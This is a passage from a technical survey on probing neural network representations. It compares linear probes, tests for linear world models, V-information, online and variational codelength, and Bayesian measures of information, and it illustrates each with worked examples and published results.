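In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes could recover two numbers from an untrained network of modest width. They drew the numbers at random, used a fixed random map to turn them into 256 cosine waves, and fed these to a small ReLU network. They scored the probes by R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains. A network with random weights reached an R² of nearly 1 at a width of about 100, as good as a trained one. Alain and Bengio had earlier seen a milder effect in a digit classifier, whose untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

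### Does the property organise the representation?

High probe accuracy often leads researchers to a stronger conclusion, that the property is one of the main axes along which the network arranges its inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues give this idea a definition. A representation is a linear world model of a set of properties if

r(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where r(x) is the representation of input x, z̃(x) lists the properties after rescaling to unit variance and zero correlation, W is a fixed matrix and μ is a constant. The remainder ε(x) must be uncorrelated with the properties, and its mean squared length must be at most σ² times the total variance of W z̃(x). If σ² is 0.1, for example, the properties account for at least 91% of the variance in the activations.

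A linear probe doesn't test for this, because it can give zero weight to everything unrelated to the property. Suppose two activations equal two properties exactly, and another 198 activations of the same variance have nothing to do with them. A probe predicts the properties perfectly, although they account for only 1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose three further tests:

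- **Reverse predictivity** is the R² of a linear prediction in the opposite direction, from the properties to the activations. With k properties it cannot exceed the share of variance in the k leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This share is its ceiling.
- **Spectral concentration** rescales the k leading components to equal variance and measures what share of that variance is linear in the properties.
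- **Transfer** measures how well a probe fitted under one condition works under another.

They applied all three to the simulation at a width of 1,024. To test transfer, they fitted the probe on pairs of numbers near zero and evaluated it on pairs farther from zero.

| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
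| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. Reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, so weight decay probably pushes the property into directions with more variance. So whether a network becomes a linear world model depends on how it learns, even when probe scores are the same.

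Reverse R² differs clearly among the three networks, but so does its maximum possible value, which complicates the comparison. The random network's two leading components hold only about 25% of its variance, which caps its reverse R² at about 0.25, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is about 80% of the maximum. Its two main directions of variation therefore mostly follow the two numbers. The network with weight decay differs in that it has almost no variance in any other direction.

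Kutluozen and colleagues tested real networks on scenes of four people and two animals, drawn in two visual styles, and probed for the 12 position coordinates. The networks in the table are all vision transformers except ResNet-50, which is an older convolutional design. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained network, then for a randomly initialised copy. Transfer is the correlation between true and predicted positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

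| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
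| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Pretraining multiplies the transformers' reverse R² by about seven or more, a much larger effect than it has on the ordinary probe score. But none of them is close to being a linear world model of these positions. As DINOv3 gets larger, the probes do slightly better while the positions account for less of the variance. For ResNet-50, however, the random copy scores slightly higher than the pretrained network on the probe and much higher on transfer. On 20,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for random copies.

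The new tests can also mislead. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, probes did better on pretrained DINOv3 than on its random copy (0.42 against 0.16), yet the pretrained network's reverse R² was far lower (0.09 against 0.61). Position and size explain much of the pixel variation in such images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. Changing how the properties were coded as numbers also reversed the comparison for two of the six transformer-benchmark pairs. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the tests as necessary conditions, which can rule out a linear world model but not establish one. A low score also doesn't show that the network failed to learn the property, because a direction with little variance can still matter to later layers.

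### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail on a network that encodes everything linearly, for example when the researcher probes for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a model of the board game Othello in which linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has. If the network encodes these two facts along separate directions, colour has the XOR pattern that no linear probe can read.

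Superposition is a more general cause. The term refers to a network that represents more features than it has activations, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Representation is linear if the activations are a sum of feature directions aⱼ weighted by the feature values zⱼ. A feature is linearly accessible if some probe direction bᵢ recovers its value. The probe's output is

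bᵢ · r = Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

so every other active feature whose direction overlaps with bᵢ interferes with the reading.

The problem can occur with just three features in two dimensions. For example, suppose feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activations, feature 2 adds (0, 1) and feature 3 adds (2, 2), with at most two active at once.

| Active features | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | Is feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
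| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

All seven points are different, so the activations determine every feature. But feature 1 is active at (1, 1), which is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), and inactive at both of those points. A linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the ends, so no linear probe can classify all three points correctly. This failure would go unnoticed if features 1 and 2 never occurred together in the data, because the rule "r₁ − r₂ is above 0.5" is right for the first six rows and wrong only for the seventh.

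Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found this kind of failure in larger simulations by testing probes on combinations of features missing from the training data. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding, a nonlinear method that looks for a small set of active features to reproduce the activations, reached 92% when it had to learn the feature directions from data. Given the true directions, it reached about 97% for every number of features they tried. With many more features, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well from data, and linear probes did better.

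Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a representation needs for its features to be linearly readable. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so interference from k active features can add up to about k/√d, and keeping it small requires d to grow with k². They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no arrangement of directions avoids this, whereas nonlinear decoding needs d to grow only in proportion to k. Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply both formulas to a million features with 100 active at once, and get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear. A typical language model has around 4,096. These estimates are rough because they set the formulas' unknown constants to 1. The theorem also requires every feature to be readable in every possible combination, and a researcher probing for one property in ordinary text needs far less than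 that.

Linear probes have shown little of the predicted disadvantage on real language models. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified texts from eight datasets using the activations of Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. However, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts for testing, so nobody has yet tested the case in which linear probes should fail.

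### A claim about access only

The linear criterion is compatible with these results if it means only that a linear probe can read the property. A random network that passes the test is then not a counterexample, because a weighted sum of its activations does recover the property. The results do show, however, that passing the test is not enough to infer that the network learned the property or organises its activations around it. The same caution applies to brain recordings. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, linear decoders could identify an object's category from human visual cortex even in data sets where the neurons' responses depended entirely on shape.

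Alain and Bengio mostly make the modest claim that probes measure linear separability. But they also suggest using probes to test whether a layer contains any information about a factor, and a linear probe can fail even when that information is present.

The best reason for singling out linear probes is that each unit in the next layer depends on the current activations through a single weighted sum, so no single unit can separate labels that a linear probe cannot. The rest of the network, however, can extract more than a linear probe can. In the later layers of XLS-R, Choi and colleagues found word information that linear probes missed but that the layers above could recover after being retrained to do so.

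## Present for a reader with limited means

If later layers can recover information that a linear probe misses, how much information a layer contains seems to depend on the reader. Xu and colleagues include the reader in their definition of information. They start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors the reader may use. Each predictor f in V takes a representation r and returns a probability for every label, written f[r]. It must also return probabilities when given no representation, written f[∅]. For example, V could be all linear classifiers, or all networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units.

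The definition then has three steps:

H_V(Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Z)]

H_V(Z | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Z)]

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

"inf" means the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach. The first line, the V-entropy, is the lowest cross-entropy the reader can achieve without the representation. The second, the conditional V-entropy, is the lowest it can achieve with the representation. The difference is the V-information from R to Z. *Conditional probing* extends the definition to several inputs to measure what one input adds to the others.

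Xu and colleagues require the set of predictors V to meet one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output certain label probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every representation and when given none. Linear probes meet this condition because, when all their weights are zero, the probabilities depend only on the offsets.

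Without this condition, a reader could predict worse with the representation than without it. Suppose the only probes allowed on the XOR clusters had both weights fixed at 1. The best of them has an average loss of 1.31 bits, while an even guess has a loss of 1 bit, so the "information" would be −0.31 bits. With the condition, V-information is never negative because the best constant predictor is always available. It is also zero whenever R and Z are independent, because any probabilities that a predictor gives for a particular r are also available as a constant guess, so their average loss is at least H_V(Z).

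### Two settings of one measure

If V contains every possible predictor, it contains the one that gives each label its true probability, so H_V(Z | R) is the ordinary conditional entropy and the V-information is the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the V-information is the best gain over chance a linear probe can achieve. The XOR clusters therefore have 1 bit of V-information about Z for an unrestricted reader and none for a linear one.

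The linear setting has a familiar form when the property is a number, such as an object's position. Let each predictor in V output a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. Its mean is Wr + b when the predictor sees the representation and a constant when it doesn't. The density at z of such a distribution with mean μ is e^(−(z−μ)²)/√π, so the cost in nats is (z − μ)² + ½ ln π. Choosing the best mean in each case gives

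H_V(Z) = Var(Z) + ½ ln π

H_V(Z | R) = (mean squared error of the best linear prediction) + ½ ln π

The constants cancel. Since R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance,

I_V(R → Z) = R² × Var(Z)

The R² of a linear probe for position is thus its V-information divided by the variance of the position.

With this family, V-information can also behave unlike ordinary information. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance and the V-information by 10,000. The V-information can then exceed the mutual information, which doesn't depend on the units. For a property with a fixed set of labels, softmax probes avoid this problem because their offsets can reproduce the overall frequency of each label. H_V(Z) then equals H(Z), so the V-information cannot exceed the mutual information, and enlarging V never lowers the V-information.

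### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with encrypted messages. In the RSA cipher, anyone may know the key for encrypting, but only the recipient has the key for decrypting. Given unlimited computation, however, anybody could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, and the reverse. The two texts therefore have the same mutual information with any property Z, such as whether a message mentions an attack. Now let V be a set of ordinary language-processing models. They can predict Z from the plain text but do hardly better than chance on the encrypted text:

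I_V(plain text → Z) > I_V(encrypted text → Z) ≈ 0

Decryption is a computation on the encrypted text, so here a computation has created usable information.

Decryption leaves mutual information unchanged, so it does not violate the data processing inequality, which concerns mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe it as a violation, but only the corresponding statement about V-information fails. Let t be a computation on R and f a predictor that reads t(R). An unrestricted reader who has only R can apply t and then f, so being given t(R) is no help. A limited reader can do this only if the combined predictor, t followed by f, also belongs to V. A family of ordinary language models does not include decryption followed by a language model.

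If V does contain the combined predictor for every f, the inequality holds for V-information as well:

I_V(t(R) → Z) ≤ I_V(R → Z)

A linear map followed by a linear probe is another linear probe, so a linear map cannot increase the information available to linear probes. Any increase from one layer of a network to the next has to come from a nonlinear step such as ReLU.

V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Cryptography relies on functions believed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a family of fast algorithms, the input of such a function contains far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

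Xu and colleagues also tested the measure on videos in which two digits move according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to recover the order of the frames, just as it cannot be used to distinguish the layers of an injective network. Using their measure with an image-prediction network as V, they could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

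### Estimating it from samples

Estimating V-information takes two trained models, according to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), one that sees the input and one that doesn't. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an estimate from N samples. Suppose that every log-probability that predictors in V assign lies between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

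|estimate − true value| ≤ 4C + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

C is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely the predictors' log-probabilities can follow a random sequence of +1s and −1s across the samples. For most families in use, C shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If no representation occurs twice, the set of all predictors can follow any such sequence, so C doesn't shrink and the theorem gives no guarantee about mutual information.

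The guarantee has practical limits even for simple families. A linear softmax probe with unlimited weights can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so B is infinite unless the researcher caps the weights. The bound is also loose. Xu and colleagues derive it for linear regression with capped weights. If the representations and the property both have length at most 1, the bound for 10,000 samples at 99% confidence is at least 0.4 nats, while the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats. The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but it doesn't provide a useful error bar for a dataset of that size.

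The remaining errors are easier to see in a breakdown by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They split a trained probe's cross-entropy on a test set into four parts:

cross-entropy = H(Z | R) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The first error, ε₁, comes from restricting the reader to V and equals H_V(Z | R) − H(Z | R). The second, ε₂, arises because training on limited data doesn't find the best predictor in V. The third, ε₃, is sampling error in the test set. All three are errors in an estimate of mutual information. In an estimate of V-information, only ε₂ and ε₃ are errors, because ε₁ is part of the quantity being measured.

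In the part-of-speech results, probes did much worse with one-hot vectors than with fastText, even though one-hot vectors have at least as much V-information for multi-layer probes. This is because a word's fastText vector is a linear function of its one-hot vector, and a multi-layer probe can include that function in its first layer. The large gap in the results must therefore come mainly from ε₂. V-information is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it would take to find, so it doesn't measure how hard that predictor is to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of learning difficulty based on what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

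V-information also doesn't describe the predictor that a system actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information, although one never makes a mistake and the other is wrong half the time. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a communication system might predict badly. If the information never arrives, the system needs a better signal. If its family of predictors can't use the information, it needs a richer family. If the predictor in use is worse than the best in its family, it needs better training.

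### When one more read changes everything

The main objection to V-information is that its value depends on the choice of V. A theorem in Wu (2026), *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, shows how large that dependence can be. The reader in the theorem can look at only k cells of a binary memory, but can compute any function of their contents.

To hide one bit from this reader, fill k cells with random bits. In one further cell, store the XOR of those random bits and the hidden bit. The XOR of all k + 1 cells then gives the hidden bit, but any k of them look completely random whatever the hidden bit is. Repeating this for N independent bits gives a memory with N bits of mutual information and the following results:

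| Cells the reader may look at per question | Information available, summed over the N bits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 50% |
| k + 1 | N bits | 0% |

The XOR clusters are the smallest case, with one hidden bit and k = 1. An invertible recoding of the same cells can put each hidden bit in its own cell, where one read recovers it. Wu notes that this is an instance of V-information if the reader can report any probabilities after its reads.

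Wu also proves that the gap is small under certain conditions. Suppose a memory stores N random bits in exactly N cells, and changing one of the bits alters 1.01 cells on average. A reader who may look at only one cell per question can then get at least 80% of the information. Both results are about binary memory cells. Wu warns that applying them to a neural network requires justifying what counts as a cell and what counts as a read.

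Xu and colleagues found a milder dependence on V in real data. They trained networks to produce features that hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a given family of classifiers. On three standard datasets, the features hid the attribute from that family, but other families could usually extract more information about it. Linear guardedness has the same limitation, because nonlinear classifiers may still be able to predict the attribute.

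### Principles for choosing the reader

When a representation has a known user and purpose, the obvious choice of V is the family of predictors that user can apply. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, argue for this with a game in which Bob supplies representations and Alice classifies them with predictors from V. They prove that some predictor in V achieves the lowest possible loss exactly when Bob's representation has the greatest possible V-information about the labels. Maximising mutual information does not guarantee this, because Alice may be unable to decode the information Bob has kept.

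Dubois and colleagues tested this on images by training an encoder for classifiers of one width and then training classifiers of various widths on its output. Each classifier did best with an encoder trained for its own width, and results were worst when the classifier was narrower than that. In another experiment, they penalised representations that let predictors tell apart examples with the same label, a penalty that reduces overfitting. Alice's average loss was 1.38 when they calculated the penalty with her own family, 1.47 with a smaller family and 1.74 with a larger one. These results are good evidence for matching V to the user, but they give no guidance when the question is what a network contains and there is no particular user.

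A promise of privacy has to hold against the strongest feasible reader. Xu and colleagues compare this to modern cryptography, which defines security against adversaries with limited computing power. But nobody can list all feasible attacks. For very expressive families, Pimentel and colleagues expect ε₂ to outweigh ε₁, so the score would mostly reflect how well training went. The family of feasible readers also grows as people invent new methods. For an attacker who has a model's weights and its activations at every position, it now includes SIPIT, the algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts exactly. Against that attacker, V-information gives nearly the same answer as mutual information.

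Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the family V from a symmetry. They prove that if two networks give the same output scores for every input, then under standard assumptions their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. If probes in V could recover a property from one of these networks but not the other, the result would depend on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require V to be unchanged by such maps. They also require it to be shallow, meaning that every probe's score is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. Apart from the trivial case of a score that is always zero, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements, and linear probes are the degree 1 case.

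The principle doesn't specify the degree, which can change the answer. When Lee and Kondor embedded the XOR clusters in 64 dimensions, linear probes performed at chance, while quadratic probes were always right. They also tested probes for subject–verb agreement, the example that motivated those clusters, in three Pythia language models. These probes combined the scores of simpler linear probes on the subject and the verb. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen disagreeing pair.

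| Probe | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 to 0.755 |
| Quadratic with one product of two weighted sums | 0.901 to 0.955 |
| Quadratic with all products | 0.819 to 0.872 |

The last family contains the one above it, so its best member must do at least as well. The last family's lower score is due to overfitting, a case of ε₂ that could easily be mistaken for missing information. The symmetry argument is proved only for the last layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open which families suit earlier layers.

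### The network's own next component

To measure what a network could use, Pimentel and colleagues propose choosing V based on the network's architecture. Their architectural bottleneck principle holds that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the representation. For the last layer of a classifier, that component is a linear map and a softmax, so the principle is consistent with Alain and Bengio's use of linear probes there.

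They applied it to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that see several words at once. A head multiplies the vectors of words i and j by two learned matrices, K and Q, and turns the results into weights:

w_ij = exp((K r_i) · (Q r_j)) / Σ exp((K r_i) · (Q r_j′))

where the sum runs over all words j′ in the sentence. The property was the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe had the form of a head, but with new matrices that the researchers trained for the task. They made the probability of a tree proportional to the product of the weights along its links, and used a result called the matrix–tree theorem to sum over all possible trees. To estimate H_V(Z), they replaced the representations with vectors that indicated only each word's position.

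A deep network estimated the mutual information between an English sentence and its syntax tree at 31.2 bits. The table shows how much of that information the probe built like an attention head could extract at each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | V-information | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

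The shares are approximate because both quantities are differences between trained models' cross-entropies. Even so, the result separates trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information cannot do. A single head could extract most of the tree only from the trained networks. The same was true in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. Forcing the probe's K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier probes for syntax, lowered the best English result to 23 bits.

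A probe with the same structure as an attention head measures what a head could extract if training had set its matrices for that purpose. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's actual heads, none of the resulting attention patterns closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads may each extract part of the tree, or they may not use syntax trees at all. V-information gives only an upper limit on what a component extracts, and Pimentel and colleagues don't know how close the actual amount is to that limit.

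The principle also doesn't specify which component counts as the reader. A single head, a whole layer and all the remaining layers may be able to extract different amounts of information. This isn't a weakness for a claim about a particular component, because that component is the reader.

### Comparing two representations

The choice of V matters just as much for the claim that two networks contain the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures similarity by how well the best map in V reconstructs each representation from the other, taking the lower of the two scores. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, similarity was lowest when V allowed only rotations and reflections, higher when it also allowed rescaling, and highest when it allowed any affine map. Two layers that look different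 to a restricted reader can therefore look nearly identical to a more flexible one.

They also connected layers through "stitching", in which a trained map feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. This often worked much better in one direction than the other. A successful stitch from network A to network B shows that A contains what B's later layers need for the task, but B may still lack information that A has.

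Researchers who use standard similarity scores have in effect chosen a family, V. In fully connected networks, two of these scores, CKA and RSA, closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations, reflections and rescaling, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91. Almudévar and Ortega regard having to choose V as a "crucial design freedom" rather than a defect. This is a fair answer to the objection that the choice is arbitrary, as long as researchers state which family they chose, because the same two layers can count as equivalent under affine maps and different under rotations. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers, compared each with others of the same broad type, and included no transformers.

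## Present to the degree that it is easy to learn to extract

Voita and Titov account for the effort of learning a good predictor, which V-information leaves out. On their view, a representation contains a property to a greater degree if a probe can learn to read it from less data or with a simpler rule. Their measure is codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

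Voita and Titov describe the measure with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, the average number of bits per label would be the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must convey that too.

One way to do so is the variational code, which pays for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights w. Training then produces a distribution β over the weights instead of a single value for each. The codelength is

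KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ q_w(zᵢ | rᵢ)]

where the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β ‖ α), in bits, is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels. A weight that can vary widely without hurting the predictions needs little precision and costs little. Training minimises the total, so the probe grows more complex only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds.

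The online code avoids sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels using equal probabilities for all K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ qⱼ(zᵢ | rᵢ)

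Here qⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ labels, and the inner sum runs over the next block, from label tⱼ + 1 to label tⱼ₊₁. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few labels.

### A thousand labels in four blocks

Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and compares two representations, A and B.

| Labels already sent | Labels in the block | Bits per label, A | Cost, A | Bits per label, B | Cost, B |
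|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 270 | | 370 |

The final probes perform equally well, so their cross-entropy does not distinguish the two representations. The 100-bit difference comes entirely from the middle blocks, where the probe on A has already learned most of the rule.

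Voita and Titov also divide the online codelength into two parts. The first is the number of bits the final probe would need to encode all the labels, which is 100 bits for 1,000 labels at 0.1 bits each. They interpret the remainder, 170 bits for A and 270 for B, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. Mutual information limits how much the code can be shortened, as it limits any probe's gain.

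Two codes can be equally long for different reasons. If the probe for a representation C uses 0.3 bits per label from the second block onwards and never improves, C's code is 100 + 900 × 0.3 = 370 bits. This is the same length as B's, although B's probe ends up predicting much better. *Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore keeps accuracy and complexity separate, and compares representations by the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity.

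### Random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov tested codelength in a case where accuracy is misleading. They used the language model ELMo, whose layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores context, while layers 1 and 2 use context. Their probes predicted part-of-speech tags for 950,028 words. As a control task, the probes also predicted random tags, with each word keeping the same tag wherever it occurs. The table gives the result for the real tags, then for the random ones, with codelengths in thousands of bits. A code that gave every tag the same probability would need about 5,100 thousand bits.

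| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, probably because a word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on context that layer 0 doesn't include. But the random tags take far more bits, since the probe has to learn them word by word. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. From two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

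At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov call codelength stable across designs, which is true of that ranking and of the online code for the real tags, which took 163,000 to 173,000 bits. The online code for the random tags varied more, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits.

They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. These are four of the seven tasks, with online codelengths in thousands of bits.

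| Task | Accuracy at layer 1, trained / untrained (%) | Code at layer 0 | Code at layer 1, trained | Code at layer 1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

For part of speech, the untrained layer is only 2 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 53% longer. The trained network had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons across tasks, layers and types of code. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one. This holds when the benefit is measured by their compression ratio, the length of the equal-probability code divided by the length of the actual code. But compared with layer 0,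 the untrained layer saves 62% as many bits as the trained layer for part of speech, and only 12% as many for type of phrase.

The probe's share of the code is harder to interpret than the total, because a small share can mean that a property is either very easy or almost impossible to extract. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied the online code to language models trained on different amounts of text. The probe's share was generally smallest for untrained models, from which the probe could barely learn anything.

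### Degrees of presence after debiasing

A graded measure can show how a change to a network affected its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often predict that it does simply because the sentences share words. One debiasing method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on test sentences where this shortcut fails. The compression ratio for word overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9, so each label took about 0.20 bits to encode instead of 0.31. The debiased model relied less on word overlap, but overlap was easier to extract from its representations. Probe accuracy rose too, but only from 88.8% to 93.0%.

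Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) measured how easily a probe could extract gender from a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies (*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*). Their measure, the compression ratio, is higher when gender is easier to extract. It was 4.12 with ordinary training data, 1.70 when they removed names and gendered words from the data, and 8.52 when they instead repeated examples to balance the genders within each occupation. An untrained network scored 5.61, so gender was harder to extract from the ordinary model than from an untrained one. The ratio can rank these models, but there is no obvious value at which gender starts to count as present.

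Ease of extraction also matters for what a model learns next. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that how much a feature influences a model's decisions after further training can be predicted from how extractable it was beforehand and how much evidence the new data give for it.

### Information for a learner with N examples

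Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build the amount of data into the definition of information. Their learner starts with prior beliefs about how labels relate to representations and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing a dataset d_N of N examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | R, d_N)

Each term is a cross-entropy. V-information has the same form, but it uses the best predictors in the family, while this definition uses the predictors learned from N examples.

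Under this definition, more training examples can add information, because they usually improve the learner's predictions. Processing can also add information, as it can with V-information, because a layer that puts a property into a simpler form lets the learner extract it after fewer examples.

Information can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell give the example of two independent variables and a learner who wrongly expects them to match. With two equally common labels, the learner's initial probabilities are 2/3 for a match and 1/3 for a mismatch. Half the pairs match, so the average cost is

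½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.08 bits

Without the second variable, the learner would give each outcome a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.08 bits, although the ordinary mutual information is zero.

With unlimited data, and under standard conditions, the measure converges to mutual information if the true distribution is among the learner's hypotheses, and otherwise to V-information. Pimentel and Cotterell study how fast it converges. In each of four languages, they trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the full dataset. They approximated full Bayesian updating with one best set of weights. On English part-of-speech tags, random word vectors slowly approached the score of fastText vectors. As with one-hot vectors, the gap came only from how quickly a probe can learn from each format.

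When probes learned to name grammatical relations from very few English examples, the measured information was negative for BERT and similar models but positive for fastText, because the probes had overfitted the larger vectors. In the earlier part-of-speech results, BERT had negative gains over fastText. Those gains cannot be true differences in mutual information, but they are possible under this measure, where they would mean that a learner with that much data does better with fastText.

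### When more labels reverse the ranking

Codelength depends on how many labels Alice sends, and this can change which representation has the shorter codelength. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with a parity task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s at certain fixed but unknown positions is odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the label. The other is the input itself. Once a learner has seen d linearly independent inputs with their labels, it can use this second representation to find the positions exactly by solving linear equations.

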